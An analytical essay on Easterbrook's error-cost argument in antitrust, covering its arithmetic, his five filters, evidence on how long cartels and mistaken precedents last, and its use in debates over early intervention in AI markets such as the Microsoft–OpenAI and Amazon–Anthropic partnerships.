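# Easterbrook's error-cost argument in antitrust and its use in disputes over early intervention in AI markets

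## What Easterbrook argued in 1984

The error-cost argument concerns how courts should decide antitrust cases when nobody can be sure whether a business practice helps or harms competition. Judges will get some of these cases wrong. A false positive condemns or deters conduct that does not harm competition, and a false negative allows conduct that does. In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Frank Easterbrook (1984) argued that courts should lean towards false negatives, because competition weakens a monopoly over time while a mistaken precedent tends to remain in force. He was then a law professor at the University of Chicago and soon afterwards became a federal appeals judge. Opponents of early intervention in AI markets now rely on his argument, and supporters try to rebut it.

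US antitrust law rests on a few short statutes that leave most of the detail to judges, who have worked out case by case which practices break the law. A Supreme Court ruling binds every lower court until the Court or Congress changes it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Its section 2 prohibits monopolization, which roughly means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out instead of outdoing them. Simply having a monopoly is legal, and so is charging a monopoly price. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Government agencies bring some cases, but private companies and customers bring many more, partly because a winning plaintiff collects three times its losses.

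Judges apply a per se rule to a few categories of practice, and price-fixing among rivals is the standard example. Under this rule, they condemn the whole category without examining effects in the particular case. They assess nearly every other practice under the rule of reason, judging it by its effect on competition.

Easterbrook thought that neither the per se rule nor the rule of reason worked well. Over the previous ten years the Supreme Court had taken territorial limits on dealers out of the per se category, and had kept tying (selling one product only to customers who also take another) there in little more than name. Economists had found possible benefits in these practices, so judges could no longer condemn them automatically. More cases therefore fell under the rule of reason, which he called empty. Under the standard formula, from a 1918 case, judges had to consider the history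 and purpose of the restraint, the condition of the business before and after, and other factors. "When everything is relevant, nothing is dispositive," he wrote. Lawyers with such a list keep searching the other side's files for as long as the stakes justify it, and a firm planning a new practice cannot know in advance whether it is legal.

### Why he expected courts to err

Easterbrook's account of judicial error starts with how firms find good practices. He argued that they try dozens of things and that most fail. Those that cut costs or improve quality survive, though often no one in the firm can explain why they work. Every successful practice also takes business from competitors, and antitrust law lets those competitors sue. The case therefore tends to reach a judge before economists have worked out what the practice does. The judge sees a failed rival and a defendant with no good explanation,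 is "not persuaded", and forbids the practice, believing that a ban can do little harm. Easterbrook called this habit the "inhospitality tradition", a phrase he took from the antitrust scholar Donald Turner.

One of his examples is Sealy, a joint venture of about 30 mattress makers who shared a brand and divided up the territories where each could sell it. Most of them also made other brands that competed with Sealy, and all of them faced hundreds of other rivals. In 1967 the Supreme Court held the territorial limits illegal per se because the parties were competitors. Easterbrook argued that the arrangement could not have hurt mattress buyers and may well have helped them.

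He also offered a reason why such mistakes last. Once a court has outlawed a practice, a defendant's safest answer to a lawsuit is to deny having used it. Hardly anyone will admit the conduct and argue that it was beneficial, so judges rarely get the chance to reconsider. Firms that would have gained from lifting the ban have already dropped the practice, and firms that the ban protects from competition will defend the ban.

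### The three costs and the three reasons

Scholars were weighing legal errors against one another before 1984. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the design of legal rules as an economic problem, and in 1979 Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick applied this kind of analysis to predatory pricing, the tactic of cutting prices below cost to drive rivals out. Easterbrook cited both and described his contribution as "generalizing it to all of antitrust". Scholars still disagree about who deserves credit. Manne and Wright (2009), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, trace the framework's use in antitrust to Easterbrook, whereas Jonathan Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, gives priority to the earlier work. Priest (2010), in *The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition*, finds that the Chicago scholars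 Aaron Director and Ronald Coase already held the article's main attitudes, trust in markets and an expectation of judicial error.

The framework itself is a sum. Easterbrook wanted the legal system to minimize the total of three costs:

- the harm from anticompetitive practices that escape condemnation
- the loss from competitive practices that courts condemn or that firms abandon out of fear
- the expense of running the system, including litigation

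Adding up these costs does not inherently favor defendants. Baker, who is among the sharpest critics of how conservatives have used the argument, calls the underlying decision theory a neutral tool, and someone who believed that monopolies last and precedents fade could use it to argue for tougher rules. He also stresses that most of the costs arise outside the courtroom, where a count of mistaken verdicts would miss them. If the penalty for parking at a fire hydrant were ruinous, nobody would park there and no court would convict the wrong driver, but a doctor rushing to a patient would lose minutes looking for another space.

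Easterbrook gave three reasons for moving from the neutral sum to a lenient rule. One was that most cooperation between businesses is beneficial, so a court that excuses a practice it does not understand will seldom do harm. Economists can construct cases in which an ordinarily useful practice hurts consumers, but looking for real instances is expensive and deters good conduct.

Easterbrook's next argument concerned how long errors last. "Monopoly is self-destructive," he wrote, because high prices eventually attract new sellers, while no comparable process removes a mistaken Supreme Court decision. He conceded that the market's correction might take a long time and that society would lose in the meantime. He saw speeding up that correction as the main purpose of antitrust law.

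His remaining reason concerns the size of the two losses. Easterbrook wrote that a beneficial practice saves money on every unit, while a monopolistic one imposes a loss only on the output withheld. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10, with 100 units sold. A practice then gives the seller enough market power (the ability to raise prices significantly without losing so many sales that the increase is unprofitable) to charge $11, and sales fall to 90. The ten lost sales were worth between $10 and $11 each to their buyers, so if those values are evenly spread, the economy loses about $5. If the same practice also cuts production costs by six cents a unit, it saves $5.40 over 90 units. A 0.6% cost saving therefore more than offsets the loss from a 10% price rise.

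The result depends on which losses are counted. The calculation leaves out the extra $90 that buyers of the remaining 90 units pay, because the seller gains what they lose. If only customers' losses count, the harm is $95. Easterbrook also admitted in a footnote that firms spend resources to get and keep monopoly profits, so the total loss "could be much larger" than the standard measure. He said the extra was very hard to estimate and did not pursue it. In the example, a seller that spent the whole $90 on securing its position would raise the social loss from $5 to $95, far more than the six-cent saving would cover.

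### The tying example

In his best-known illustration, Easterbrook supposed that 5% of tying arrangements are harmful and that courts err 10% of the time. Of 1,000 arrangements brought to court, judges would correctly condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly condemn 95 of the 950 harmless ones, or about two harmless arrangements for each harmful one. He thought the true error rate might be higher, because appeals courts had reversed 17.3% of the civil antitrust cases they heard in 1983 and because economic mistakes are harder to spot than legal ones.

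The arithmetic is right, but the answer changes quickly with the assumed share of harmful cases. With the error rate held at 10%, 1,000 cases come out as follows:

| Share of cases that are harmful | Harmful, condemned | Harmful, excused | Harmless, condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 30% | 270 | 30 | 70 |

Courts make as many correct condemnations as mistaken ones when 10% of the arrangements are harmful, and in general whenever the harmful share equals the error rate. If 30% are harmful, courts condemn almost four harmful arrangements for each harmless one. The counts also don't measure how much harm or good each arrangement does. Even on Easterbrook's figures, enforcement would be worth having, litigation costs aside, if a harmful arrangement did a little over twice as much damage as a harmless one did good.

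The calculation could use the share of a practice that is harmful across all business conduct or only the share among cases in court. Baker points out that court cases are not a random sample. Plaintiffs and agencies pick practices that look suspicious, so tying could be harmless almost everywhere and still be harmful in many of the cases that judges see. Joshua Wright and Murat Mungan, two law professors who defend Easterbrook's position, think selection instead tends to bring harmless conduct to court. In *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021), they argue that triple damages make weak claims worth filing, and that firms have long used antitrust suits against rivals who were simply outcompeting them.

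Wright and Mungan also cite economic studies, which have found few harmful "vertical" arrangements, meaning those between firms at different stages of supply, such as a manufacturer and its retailers. Baker replies that researchers gathered nearly all of this evidence while antitrust law was in force. Harmful arrangements may be rare because firms fear being sued over them, in which case the studies cannot show what would happen under a laxer rule. He prefers a study by Alexander MacKay and David Smith, who compared US states after 2007, when the Supreme Court ended the federal per se ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices. Some states kept their own bans. The study covered more than 1,000 categories of consumer products. Where prices changed, they were usually higher in the states without a ban, and output was usually lower. Baker concludes that the practice did more harm than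 good on average. Wright has questioned how much weight the study deserves, and it covers only one practice. Still, it is the right kind of test, and its results are evidence against the assumption that courts can safely presume such practices harmless.

### The five filters

Easterbrook thought judges usually could not estimate the benefits of a practice, and he did not want them to try. He proposed five filters, simple tests that would end a case early when harm to competition was unlikely. A plaintiff would have to pass all five before a court undertook a full rule-of-reason inquiry.

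Easterbrook's first filter is market power. If the defendants have none, customers can go elsewhere, and competition from rivals will end a harmful practice faster than a court could. He complained that courts had spent more than a decade on a tying case against a lender with under 1% of the nation's credit, and just as long on a dispute over the dealer territories of a television maker with about 5% of sales and more than 100 rivals. He thought a quick look at the market would have settled both cases on the day they were filed.

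Next, the plaintiff must show that the practice could make the defendant richer by harming consumers. If the practice only loses money, the defendant will give it up without a lawsuit.

Easterbrook favored leniency for practices that might have some productive purpose, but he made an exception for naked restraints. These are agreements among rivals that limit competition and are not part of any joint productive activity, such as a price-fixing pact between otherwise unconnected firms. He wanted courts to condemn them without further inquiry, because cartels "reduce output and produce nothing in return". He thought the evidence supported enforcement here, and cited a 1982 study in which Federal Trade Commission staff found that action against electrical equipment cartels had lowered prices by 4 to 10%.

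In the remaining cases, a court would apply the third filter by checking whether firms across the industry make and distribute their products in the same way. The case would continue only if they do. If firms use different methods, customers can choose between them, and Easterbrook considered that competition sufficient protection.

Under the fourth filter, a court should check whether output fell soon after the practice began, because a monopolist raises prices by selling less. It should also check whether the practice has lasted about five years without the defendants losing much of their market share. Easterbrook believed that cartels rarely survive that long, and that a firm overcharging its customers would lose market share to cheaper sellers.

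Baker objects that Easterbrook looked at the firm's output when he should have looked at the whole industry's. Suppose a firm sells 40 units and its rivals sell 60. The firm shuts the rivals out, raises its price and now sells 70. Its own output has risen by 75%, but customers as a group get 30% less. Under Easterbrook's test, the firm's higher sales would count as a sign of efficiency. The survival test would also give the wrong result, because the firm's market share has risen. This looks like a real defect, but a court could fix it by measuring industry output instead. That would make the filter slower to apply, which would remove some of its appeal, since much of that appeal was its speed.

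The last filter is the identity of the plaintiff. Easterbrook thought that when a business rival sues, a court can often infer that the practice is good for consumers. Rivals suffer when a competitor becomes more efficient, but they profit when competitors form a cartel, because they can raise their own prices too. This reasoning works well for cartels and many mergers but badly for exclusion, where the same conduct injures both the rival and the customers, and where the excluded rival often has the best information and the strongest reason to sue. Even Robert Bork, whose book *The Antitrust Paradox* was the fullest statement of the Chicago position, later represented Netscape, a rival that Microsoft had shut out.

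Markovits (1984) opposed the proposal in *The Limits to Simplifying Antitrust*, a reply to Easterbrook in the same volume of the *Texas Law Review*.

### The Supreme Court and the standard of proof

Two years later the Supreme Court decided *Matsushita*. Two American television makers had accused 21 Japanese manufacturers of conspiring to keep prices high in Japan and using the proceeds to sell below cost in the United States. The Court thought such a scheme implausible, since the conspirators would have to bear years of losses in the hope of monopoly profits later, and it demanded stronger evidence before such a claim could go to trial. The Court wrote that mistaken inferences would be especially harmful because they would discourage price-cutting, "the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect".

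*Trinko* (2004) concerned how far antitrust law obliges a monopolist, in this case the telephone company Verizon, to deal with its competitors. Justice Scalia's opinion repeated the line from *Matsushita* and added that "the cost of false positives counsels against an undue expansion" of liability for monopolization. Wright and Mungan count at least fourteen justices who have voted for opinions that treat false positives as the more harmful error.

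It is harder to say how much of this is due to Easterbrook. *Matsushita* cited an article on predatory pricing that he had published in 1981, and the later Supreme Court citations that Wright and Mungan list are to another of his papers. The direct citations of *The Limits of Antitrust* that they list come from lower courts, including five federal appeals courts. They describe the Court's path as "convergent evolution". The justices raised the hurdles for plaintiffs one doctrine at a time rather than adopting the five filters as a package. As Baker notes, they have not declared any of the practices that Bork wanted left alone to be legal in every case.

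Wright and Mungan would go further and raise the standard of proof itself. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff wins if its claim is more likely than not to be true. They ask whether that is the right threshold in antitrust, and answer with a small model. In slightly simplified notation, let *s* be the share of defendants whose conduct is harmful, *P* the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative. Let α be the probability that the court condemns a harmless defendant and β the probability that it excuses a harmful one. The expected cost of error per case is then

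α(1 − *s*)*P* + β*sN*

A court that accepts weaker evidence lowers β and raises α. Each further reduction in β requires a larger increase in α, because harmless firms also produce weak evidence. The court should stop lowering its standard when one more step would add as much to the first term as it subtracts from the second. This means it should condemn conduct only when the odds that the conduct is harmful, given the evidence, exceed *P*/*N*, or equivalently when the probability exceeds *P*/(*P* + *N*).

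If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If a false positive costs twice as much as a false negative, the threshold rises to about 67%, and if it costs three times as much, to 75%. Lawyers sometimes read "more likely than not" to mean only that a harmful firm is more likely than a harmless one to produce this sort of evidence, regardless of how common each kind of firm is. Wright and Mungan show that the best standard is stricter than this version too, provided harmless defendants are at least as common as harmful ones.

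The mathematics is sound, but it would support the opposite conclusion equally well. If a false negative is twice as costly as a false positive, the threshold drops to 33%, and courts should condemn some conduct that is probably harmless. The result depends on whether *P* is larger than *N*, and for the theorem Wright and Mungan take that asymmetry "as given". The model also holds the amount of harmful and harmless conduct fixed, so it leaves out the deterrent effects that Baker considers central, which Wright and Mungan treat in separate work. Elsewhere in the article they defend the assumption that *P* is larger, mainly on the ground that new competitors limit the damage from a false negative, while only a later legal decision can end the damage from a false positive. They concede that direct evidence on the relative cost of the two errors is scarce.

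## Whether markets correct monopoly faster than courts correct mistakes

Easterbrook's case for leniency depends heavily on his claim that market power fades faster than mistaken precedents do. Historical records now allow a rough check of how long each lasts.

### Cartels and dominant firms

The best data concern cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less, and the longest lasted 29. Earlier studies reaching back to the late 1800s found averages between 5.3 and 8.3 years. Easterbrook had written that cartels "rarely last five years", a claim Baker calls unsupported.

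Authorities helped end about 80% of these cartels. Only 13 broke up because members cheated on one another or because outside producers took their customers. One of these was the vitamin B6 cartel, whose members gave up in 1994 after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Here the market corrected itself much as Easterbrook described, and it did so quickly. But more than a third of the cartels took steps to keep outsiders from growing, such as buying them, refusing to license technology to them or starting price wars.

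The 80% figure includes 17 cartels that ended when a member confessed in return for amnesty. Levenstein and Suslow class these as natural deaths, because a firm is more willing to confess once a cartel has stopped being profitable. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company facing charges over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, which Monsanto had undermined by refusing to join. It did not report another in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Market pressure contributed to the confession, but so did the threat of prosecution, without which Rhône-Poulenc would have had nothing to gain by confessing.

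The sample is biased in two directions. It contains only cartels that the authorities caught, so it probably misses many that fell apart within months, which makes the average too high. But most of the cartels in the sample would have lasted longer if enforcement hadn't ended them.

Evidence on single dominant firms is thinner. David Evans and Jorge Padilla, two economists who favor lenient rules, list General Motors, IBM, RCA, Kodak, Xerox, U.S. Steel and Harley-Davidson as near-monopolies that eventually faded. Baker uses the same list against them, because these firms generally stayed dominant for decades. Evans and Padilla concede that the positions were "not ephemeral". The list can't show how fast dominance usually erodes, since it includes only firms that lost it. Competition also wasn't always the only pressure on these firms. The US government sued IBM in 1969, and Xerox settled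 an antitrust case in 1975 by agreeing to license its patents to rivals.

One reason markets can be slow to correct monopoly is that a high price doesn't guarantee a newcomer a profit, since the established firm may cut its price when the newcomer enters. Economists once argued that airlines were an exception because a carrier could move its planes to any route where fares were high. By 1986, two of the theory's originators, William Baumol and Robert Willig, had backed away from applying it to airlines.

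Dominant firms can also block the entry that is supposed to correct their monopoly power. Baker cites the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper that tried to protect its monopoly from a new radio station, and Visa and MasterCard, whose rules stopped banks from issuing rival cards with new features. Devlin and Jacobs add in *Antitrust Error* (2010) that Microsoft's operating system still had no effective challenger years after the company lost its antitrust case. They ask how the market alone could be expected to repair such damage when the market and legal remedies together had failed. This is a fair objection to Easterbrook, but it also raises doubts about the remedies.

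### Dr. Miles and other precedents

The usual example of a lasting judicial mistake is the per se ban on resale price maintenance, in which manufacturers set minimum retail prices. The main argument for the practice is that a guaranteed margin encourages shops to offer better service. The Supreme Court imposed the ban in *Dr. Miles* (1911) and lifted it 96 years later in *Leegin* (2007). Manne notes in *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020) that at least one economist had undercut the Court's reasoning by 1916, and that a 1960 article by Lester Telser persuaded most of the profession, almost 50 years before the Court changed the law.

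Baker replies that the rule had lost much of its force well before 2007. In *Colgate*, decided only eight years after *Dr. Miles*, the Court allowed a manufacturer to announce its resale prices in advance and stop supplying any shop that undercut them. Congress let states permit minimum-price agreements in certain industries until 1975. In the 1980s the Court demanded stronger proof from plaintiffs who challenged such arrangements. Devlin and Jacobs go further and argue that manufacturers had in effect regained the right to set resale prices.

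That seems too strong. If the old rule had no longer had any effect, ending it would hardly have produced the differences that MacKay and Smith found between states. But their finding is awkward for both sides. It suggests that the rule still restrained manufacturers after nearly a century, as Easterbrook's argument would predict, but also that it was protecting consumers, in which case *Dr. Miles* was not a false positive.

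Other precedents did not last as long. The per se ban on dealer territories began with *Schwinn* (1967) and lasted ten years, so the Court had already dropped it when Easterbrook wrote. *Albrecht* (1968), which stopped manufacturers from setting maximum resale prices, lasted 29 years. In *Von's Grocery* (1966) the Court blocked a merger that would have created a supermarket chain with less than 8% of its market. The Court has never overruled its merger decisions of that period, but lower courts stopped following them long ago. Baker also cites *Appalachian Coals* (1933), which the Court abandoned after seven years. That case is weaker support for him, because the Court's error there was to allow competing coal producers to sell through a joint agency. It shows that the Court can change its mind quickly, but not how long mistaken bans last.

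### A rough comparison of the two errors

A simple model shows how much these durations matter. It is only an illustration, and none of these authors uses it. Suppose that a false positive and a false negative each cost society $1 for every year they last, and that costs one year later count for 5% less. If an error ends at a yearly rate *x*, its expected total cost in today's money is

1/(0.05 + *x*)

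An error that never ended would cost $20. One that lasts eight years on average costs about $5.70, and a ban that lasts 96 years on average costs about $16.60.

Wright and Mungan's threshold for condemning a practice is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. The threshold is then 16.6/(16.6 + 5.7), or about 74%, which is well above 50% and supports Easterbrook.

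But the eight-year figure mostly reflects enforcement, and his claim was about markets. If only the 20% of cartels that ended without the authorities count as market correction, the yearly rate falls to about 0.025. A false negative then costs $13.30, and the threshold drops to 55%. Treating the amnesty cases as market correction too gives 61%. The same calculation for the shorter-lived precedents produces lower thresholds:

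| Precedent | Years in force | All cartel endings | Market and amnesty endings | Market endings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schwinn* | 10 | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| *Albrecht* | 29 | 67% | 53% | 47% |
| *Dr. Miles* | 96 | 74% | 61% | 55% |

The last column fits Easterbrook's premise best. If a court rules that a practice is legal, enforcement can no longer end it, and society has to wait for the market to do so. In that column, even a mistake as durable as *Dr. Miles* raises the threshold only slightly above 50%, and the other two lower it.

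None of these percentages is precise enough to guide a court. *Dr. Miles* is an extreme case, and because short-lived cartels are missing from the data, markets may correct monopoly faster than the durations in the table imply. Cartels are also an imperfect stand-in for single-firm monopolies, and Easterbrook never meant his leniency to apply to them. A single firm has no partners who might cheat or confess, so its power could last longer, but it may also be more exposed to a change in technology. The table does show how much the answer depends on which durations go into the formula, which supports Baker's complaint about the assumptions that conservatives put into a neutral tool.

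The 55% threshold also assumes that false positives and false negatives do equal damage each year, which Easterbrook would have rejected. If a false positive does twice as much damage each year as a false negative, the threshold rises to 71%. Devlin and Jacobs argue that a firm that can't use its preferred practice will adopt the next-best one, so society loses only the difference between them. If the substitute preserves half the benefit, the threshold falls from 55% to 38%. They also point out that the number of errors matters as well as the harm from each. Even if a false positive is always worse than a false negative, courts that commit ten false negatives for every false positive may be erring too far towards leniency.

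Another problem with comparing one monopoly with one precedent is that lenient decisions also set precedents. Baker cites agreements in which the maker of a brand-name drug paid a generic competitor to drop its challenge to the patent and delay its cheaper version. Lower courts largely protected these deals from antitrust suits for about a decade, until the Supreme Court decided *Actavis* (2013). The Federal Trade Commission estimated that the deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. Each deal eventually expired, but companies could keep signing new ones while the lenient rule stood, so the false negative lasted as long as the precedent. If lenient and strict precedents are equally durable, the timing argument no longer applies and the threshold returns to 50%.

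Manne accepts that markets may take a long time to correct monopoly, but says Easterbrook needed to show only that courts are slower. He argues that harmful conduct leaves victims, such as customers or rivals, who can complain to another agency, sue in another court or go to another country. A government can also break up a merger it once allowed. When firms have abandoned a useful practice, there are no such victims to complain, which reinforces Easterbrook's point that judges rarely get the chance to reconsider a ban.

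Manne thinks this makes the worst rules the hardest to remove. If a court clearly banned all mergers above a certain size, almost nobody would attempt one, so hardly any test cases would arise. This is a good reason to distrust the table, which includes only precedents that somebody brought back to the Supreme Court. Including mistaken bans that no one has challenged would lengthen the average. But his argument about victims relies on further legal action and assumes that the first court's decision left room for another case, while Easterbrook's premise was that the market would do the correcting.

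### Markups and mergers

The critics also cite what has happened across the economy since courts became more lenient. In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp (2022) argues that Easterbrook was "writing defensively" in 1984 because the economics behind his position was already in decline. George Stigler and Milton Friedman had promoted models in which competition nearly always prevails unless government restrains it. By the 1980s, economists who studied particular industries were turning to models of imperfect competition, which they found easier to test against data. In these models, firms can keep some market power. Hovenkamp concludes that US merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s, and that the error-cost framework survives mainly because firms that profit from weak enforcement promote it. Even if he is right about their motives, that wouldn't show that markets correct themselves slowly.

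In an earlier article, Hovenkamp and the economist Fiona Scott Morton cited rising markups (the gap between a firm's prices and its costs) and an increase in profits from 2% to 14% of the US economy over three decades. Manne disputes both the numbers and the explanation. He cites research that finds smaller increases in markups and a study that puts recent profits within their historical range. Another study, covering 1990 to 2014, finds that large firms' share of sales rose nationally but fell in local markets, as national chains opened branches in new places. A shopper might have more stores to choose from even as the national figures show fewer companies. Carlton (2023) later pointed to a 2022 paper by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Cody Tuttle that used different methods and also produced lower markup estimates.

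Studies of completed mergers test enforcement more directly, by checking whether prices rose after the authorities allowed a deal. John Kwoka used such studies in a 2015 book to argue that merger control had become too weak. Michael Vita and David Osinski of the Federal Trade Commission reexamined the seven mergers from the 2000s in his evidence. They found no price increase in four. The results for a fifth were disputed, and a sixth had faced a successful legal challenge. They thought only Whirlpool's purchase of Maytag, a rival appliance maker, suggested lax enforcement. Seven mergers are too few to settle the matter. Manne adds that this kind of study can detect only false negatives, because nobody can measure prices after a merger that never happened.

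This evidence bears much more on how common market power is than on how long it lasts. Average markups could rise because the same firms stay dominant for decades, or because more firms have a few profitable years each. The durations of individual cartels and monopolies are better evidence on Easterbrook's premise, though there are fewer of them.

### Innovation

Defenders of the premise think it applies especially well where technology changes quickly. Manne and Wright (2010), in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, argue that innovation makes false positives more likely and more harmful. New products often come with unfamiliar business practices, which economists have tended to explain at first as attempts at monopoly, recognizing their benefits only later. Courts have been similarly hostile. A mistaken ruling may discourage later inventions as well as the one in dispute.

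Economists have also sometimes trusted markets too much at first, as they did with airlines. Bork wrote in 1978 that predatory pricing was "most unlikely to exist", but Baker lists later studies that found examples in sugar refining, British shipping, early telephone service and other industries. Bruce Kobayashi, a law professor who reviewed some of this work, accepted that four of the studies were consistent with predation, but objected that they often did not establish whether the price wars were illegal by modern standards or had made society worse off.

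Baker also argues that innovation raises the cost of false negatives. Firms invent partly to escape competition, and a dominant firm may spend more on research when its rivals do. If it can shut out a new technology instead, customers never get the chance to buy the resulting product, and that loss is as hard to see as the abandoned practices that worry Manne. In the model above, doubling the yearly cost of both errors changes none of the thresholds. Innovation therefore justifies more leniency only if it raises the cost of false positives by a larger factor than the cost of false negatives, or makes market power fade sooner. Faster fading is plausible where a new technology lets outsiders bypass the dominant firm, but much less so where that firm controls something the newcomers need.

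## What AI markets have shown since 2022

OpenAI had no search engine, social network or cloud business when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It soon led the market for AI chatbots, ahead of Google, whose researchers had published the design underlying ChatGPT. But OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers and relied heavily on Microsoft's money. Opponents of early intervention stress that a newcomer overtook established companies, while supporters point to how much it depended on Microsoft.

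### Whether data decided who led

In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that large technology companies controlled computing power and training data, which AI developers need, and might use them to entrench their position. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer, of the International Center for Law & Economics, disputed such fears in two submissions, both titled *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. One went to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) (Manne, Auer and Zuniga, 2024), and the other made much the same case to the US Justice Department (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024).

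They argued that if data were decisive, Google and Meta should have won. Instead, OpenAI led in chatbots, while Google's Bard and Meta's Llama struggled to attract users. They also argued that the large companies regulators worried about were the ones best able to challenge OpenAI, so an authority that stopped these companies from backing startups or launching their own chatbots would protect the leader. In Easterbrook's terms, that would be a false positive that also hindered market correction.

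Events have supported this last point. Google has caught up, and its Gemini 4 is now among the strongest models, alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But this recovery also weakens the argument about data. Bard's slow start was good evidence that Google's data gave it no quick victory, though it gave little reason to think that Google's advantages would not matter over several years.

Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, adds that developers who lack data can license it, generate it artificially, or train a small model on a larger one's output. He cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as the older GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. On some benchmarks, the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which anyone can download, shrank from 8.04% to 1.70% in 13 months. Neither figure measures the cost of building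 the best model, which Abbott accepts is high.

Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and Kevin Frazier are more worried. They describe a loop in which better models attract more users, whose data makes the models better still, and they note that Google can also draw on YouTube, and Meta on Instagram. So far, though, the evidence has supported the FTC's concern about computing power more than its concern about data. Even Barnett (2026), who argues against what he calls "preemptive" antitrust in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, says that a partnership with a cloud company or similar backer "may have been a predicate condition" for OpenAI's entry.

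### Instagram and WhatsApp

Supporters of early action rely heavily on Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In *Missed timing undermines Big Tech competition*, Madhavi Singh (2025) argues that regulators allowed both deals because they feared false positives and expected the market to correct itself. Singh wrote the commentary for Project Syndicate, and the Oman Observer also ran it, without her name, as *Antitrust delayed is antitrust denied*.

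In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's attempt to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp by Meta, Facebook's parent company. He found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC had not proved a monopoly. Responding to the ruling, Singh objects that a court deciding so long after a deal has to imagine what Instagram would have become on its own, and that predicting a deal's effects in advance is easier. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Learn From Meta's Antitrust Case What Not To Do With AI* (2025) draws the opposite lesson and warns that a case against AI companies could be just as long and fruitless.

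The ruling doesn't settle whether approving the deals was a false negative. Boasberg decided whether Meta had a monopoly by the time of the trial, not how the purchases affected competition before TikTok grew. Facebook's intentions are fairly clear, since Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2008 that "it is better to buy than to compete". The effects are harder to measure. Barnett argues that leaders in digital markets don't last, citing a survey in which the share of US teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. But Instagram, which Facebook's owner had already bought, rose from 52% to 62% in the same survey, so one of the services gaining on Facebook belonged to the same company. The purchases probably weakened competition for some years, though nobody can say by how much.

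Skrmetti and Frazier fear that AI companies will repeat the pattern by buying startups before the startups become rivals. They point to a study of the drug industry by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, in which companies that bought a drug project overlapping with one of their own were 23.4% less likely to continue developing it than buyers without an overlap. One policy they float would make dominant AI firms prove that a purchase is harmless. Another would approve a deal on condition that the buyer sells the business if the market later becomes too concentrated. That condition would limit how long a wrongly approved deal, or false negative, does harm, but a buyer who might have to sell would have less reason to invest.

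They concede that predicting the AI market now is like picking a college basketball champion 15 years ahead by looking at local schoolchildren. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either monopoly or competition.

Michal Gal, a competition-law scholar, expects more false negatives for a different reason. She argues that existing legal presumptions suited markets better when people made the decisions. US law, for example, generally lets rivals match each other's prices as long as they have not agreed to do so, and many economists thought such coordination was hard to sustain among more than a few sellers. Pricing software can track every rival's prices and respond immediately, which could make coordination easier and cause the lenient rule to permit more harm. Her concern applies to any industry that uses such software, so it has little bearing on whether a few companies will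 control AI models.

### The partnerships with cloud companies

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and committed about $13 billion. In return it received access to OpenAI's technology and a capped share of its profits, and OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Critics feared that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from its rivals or use the deal to dominate AI.

The arrangement has since loosened. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business, and in October it gave up that right too. OpenAI now also buys computing from Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, and has undercut Microsoft's prices to business customers. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI under the October agreement, which also kept some of OpenAI's sales to software developers on Azure.

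Anthropic has had several backers from early on. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips and make Amazon its "primary" cloud provider. Manne and colleagues noted that Anthropic was then worth $18.4 billion and that Amazon reportedly received no board seat. Google also holds a large stake, without voting rights, and supplies Anthropic with chips. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

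Barnett sees these deals as a sensible division of labor between companies with money and computing power and companies with ideas. He says critics must show how OpenAI could realistically have entered as quickly without Microsoft. That is a fair demand, but it is a better defense of the investment than of each term. OpenAI kept growing after its exclusivity ended, so exclusivity was evidently not essential by 2025, although Microsoft might not have taken the early risk without it.

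Authorities investigated most of these partnerships and blocked none. Barnett lists many of their inquiries in an appendix, and the main European outcomes were as follows:

| Deal | Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK | Closed, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but not control |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK | Closed, September 2024 | UK sales and market shares too small |
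| Google–Anthropic | UK | Closed, November 2024 | Not enough influence to count as a merger |
| Microsoft–Inflection | UK | Cleared, September 2024 | Little loss of competition |
| Microsoft–Inflection | EU | Closed, September 2024 | National authorities withdrew their requests |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Germany | Closed, late 2024 | German sales too small |

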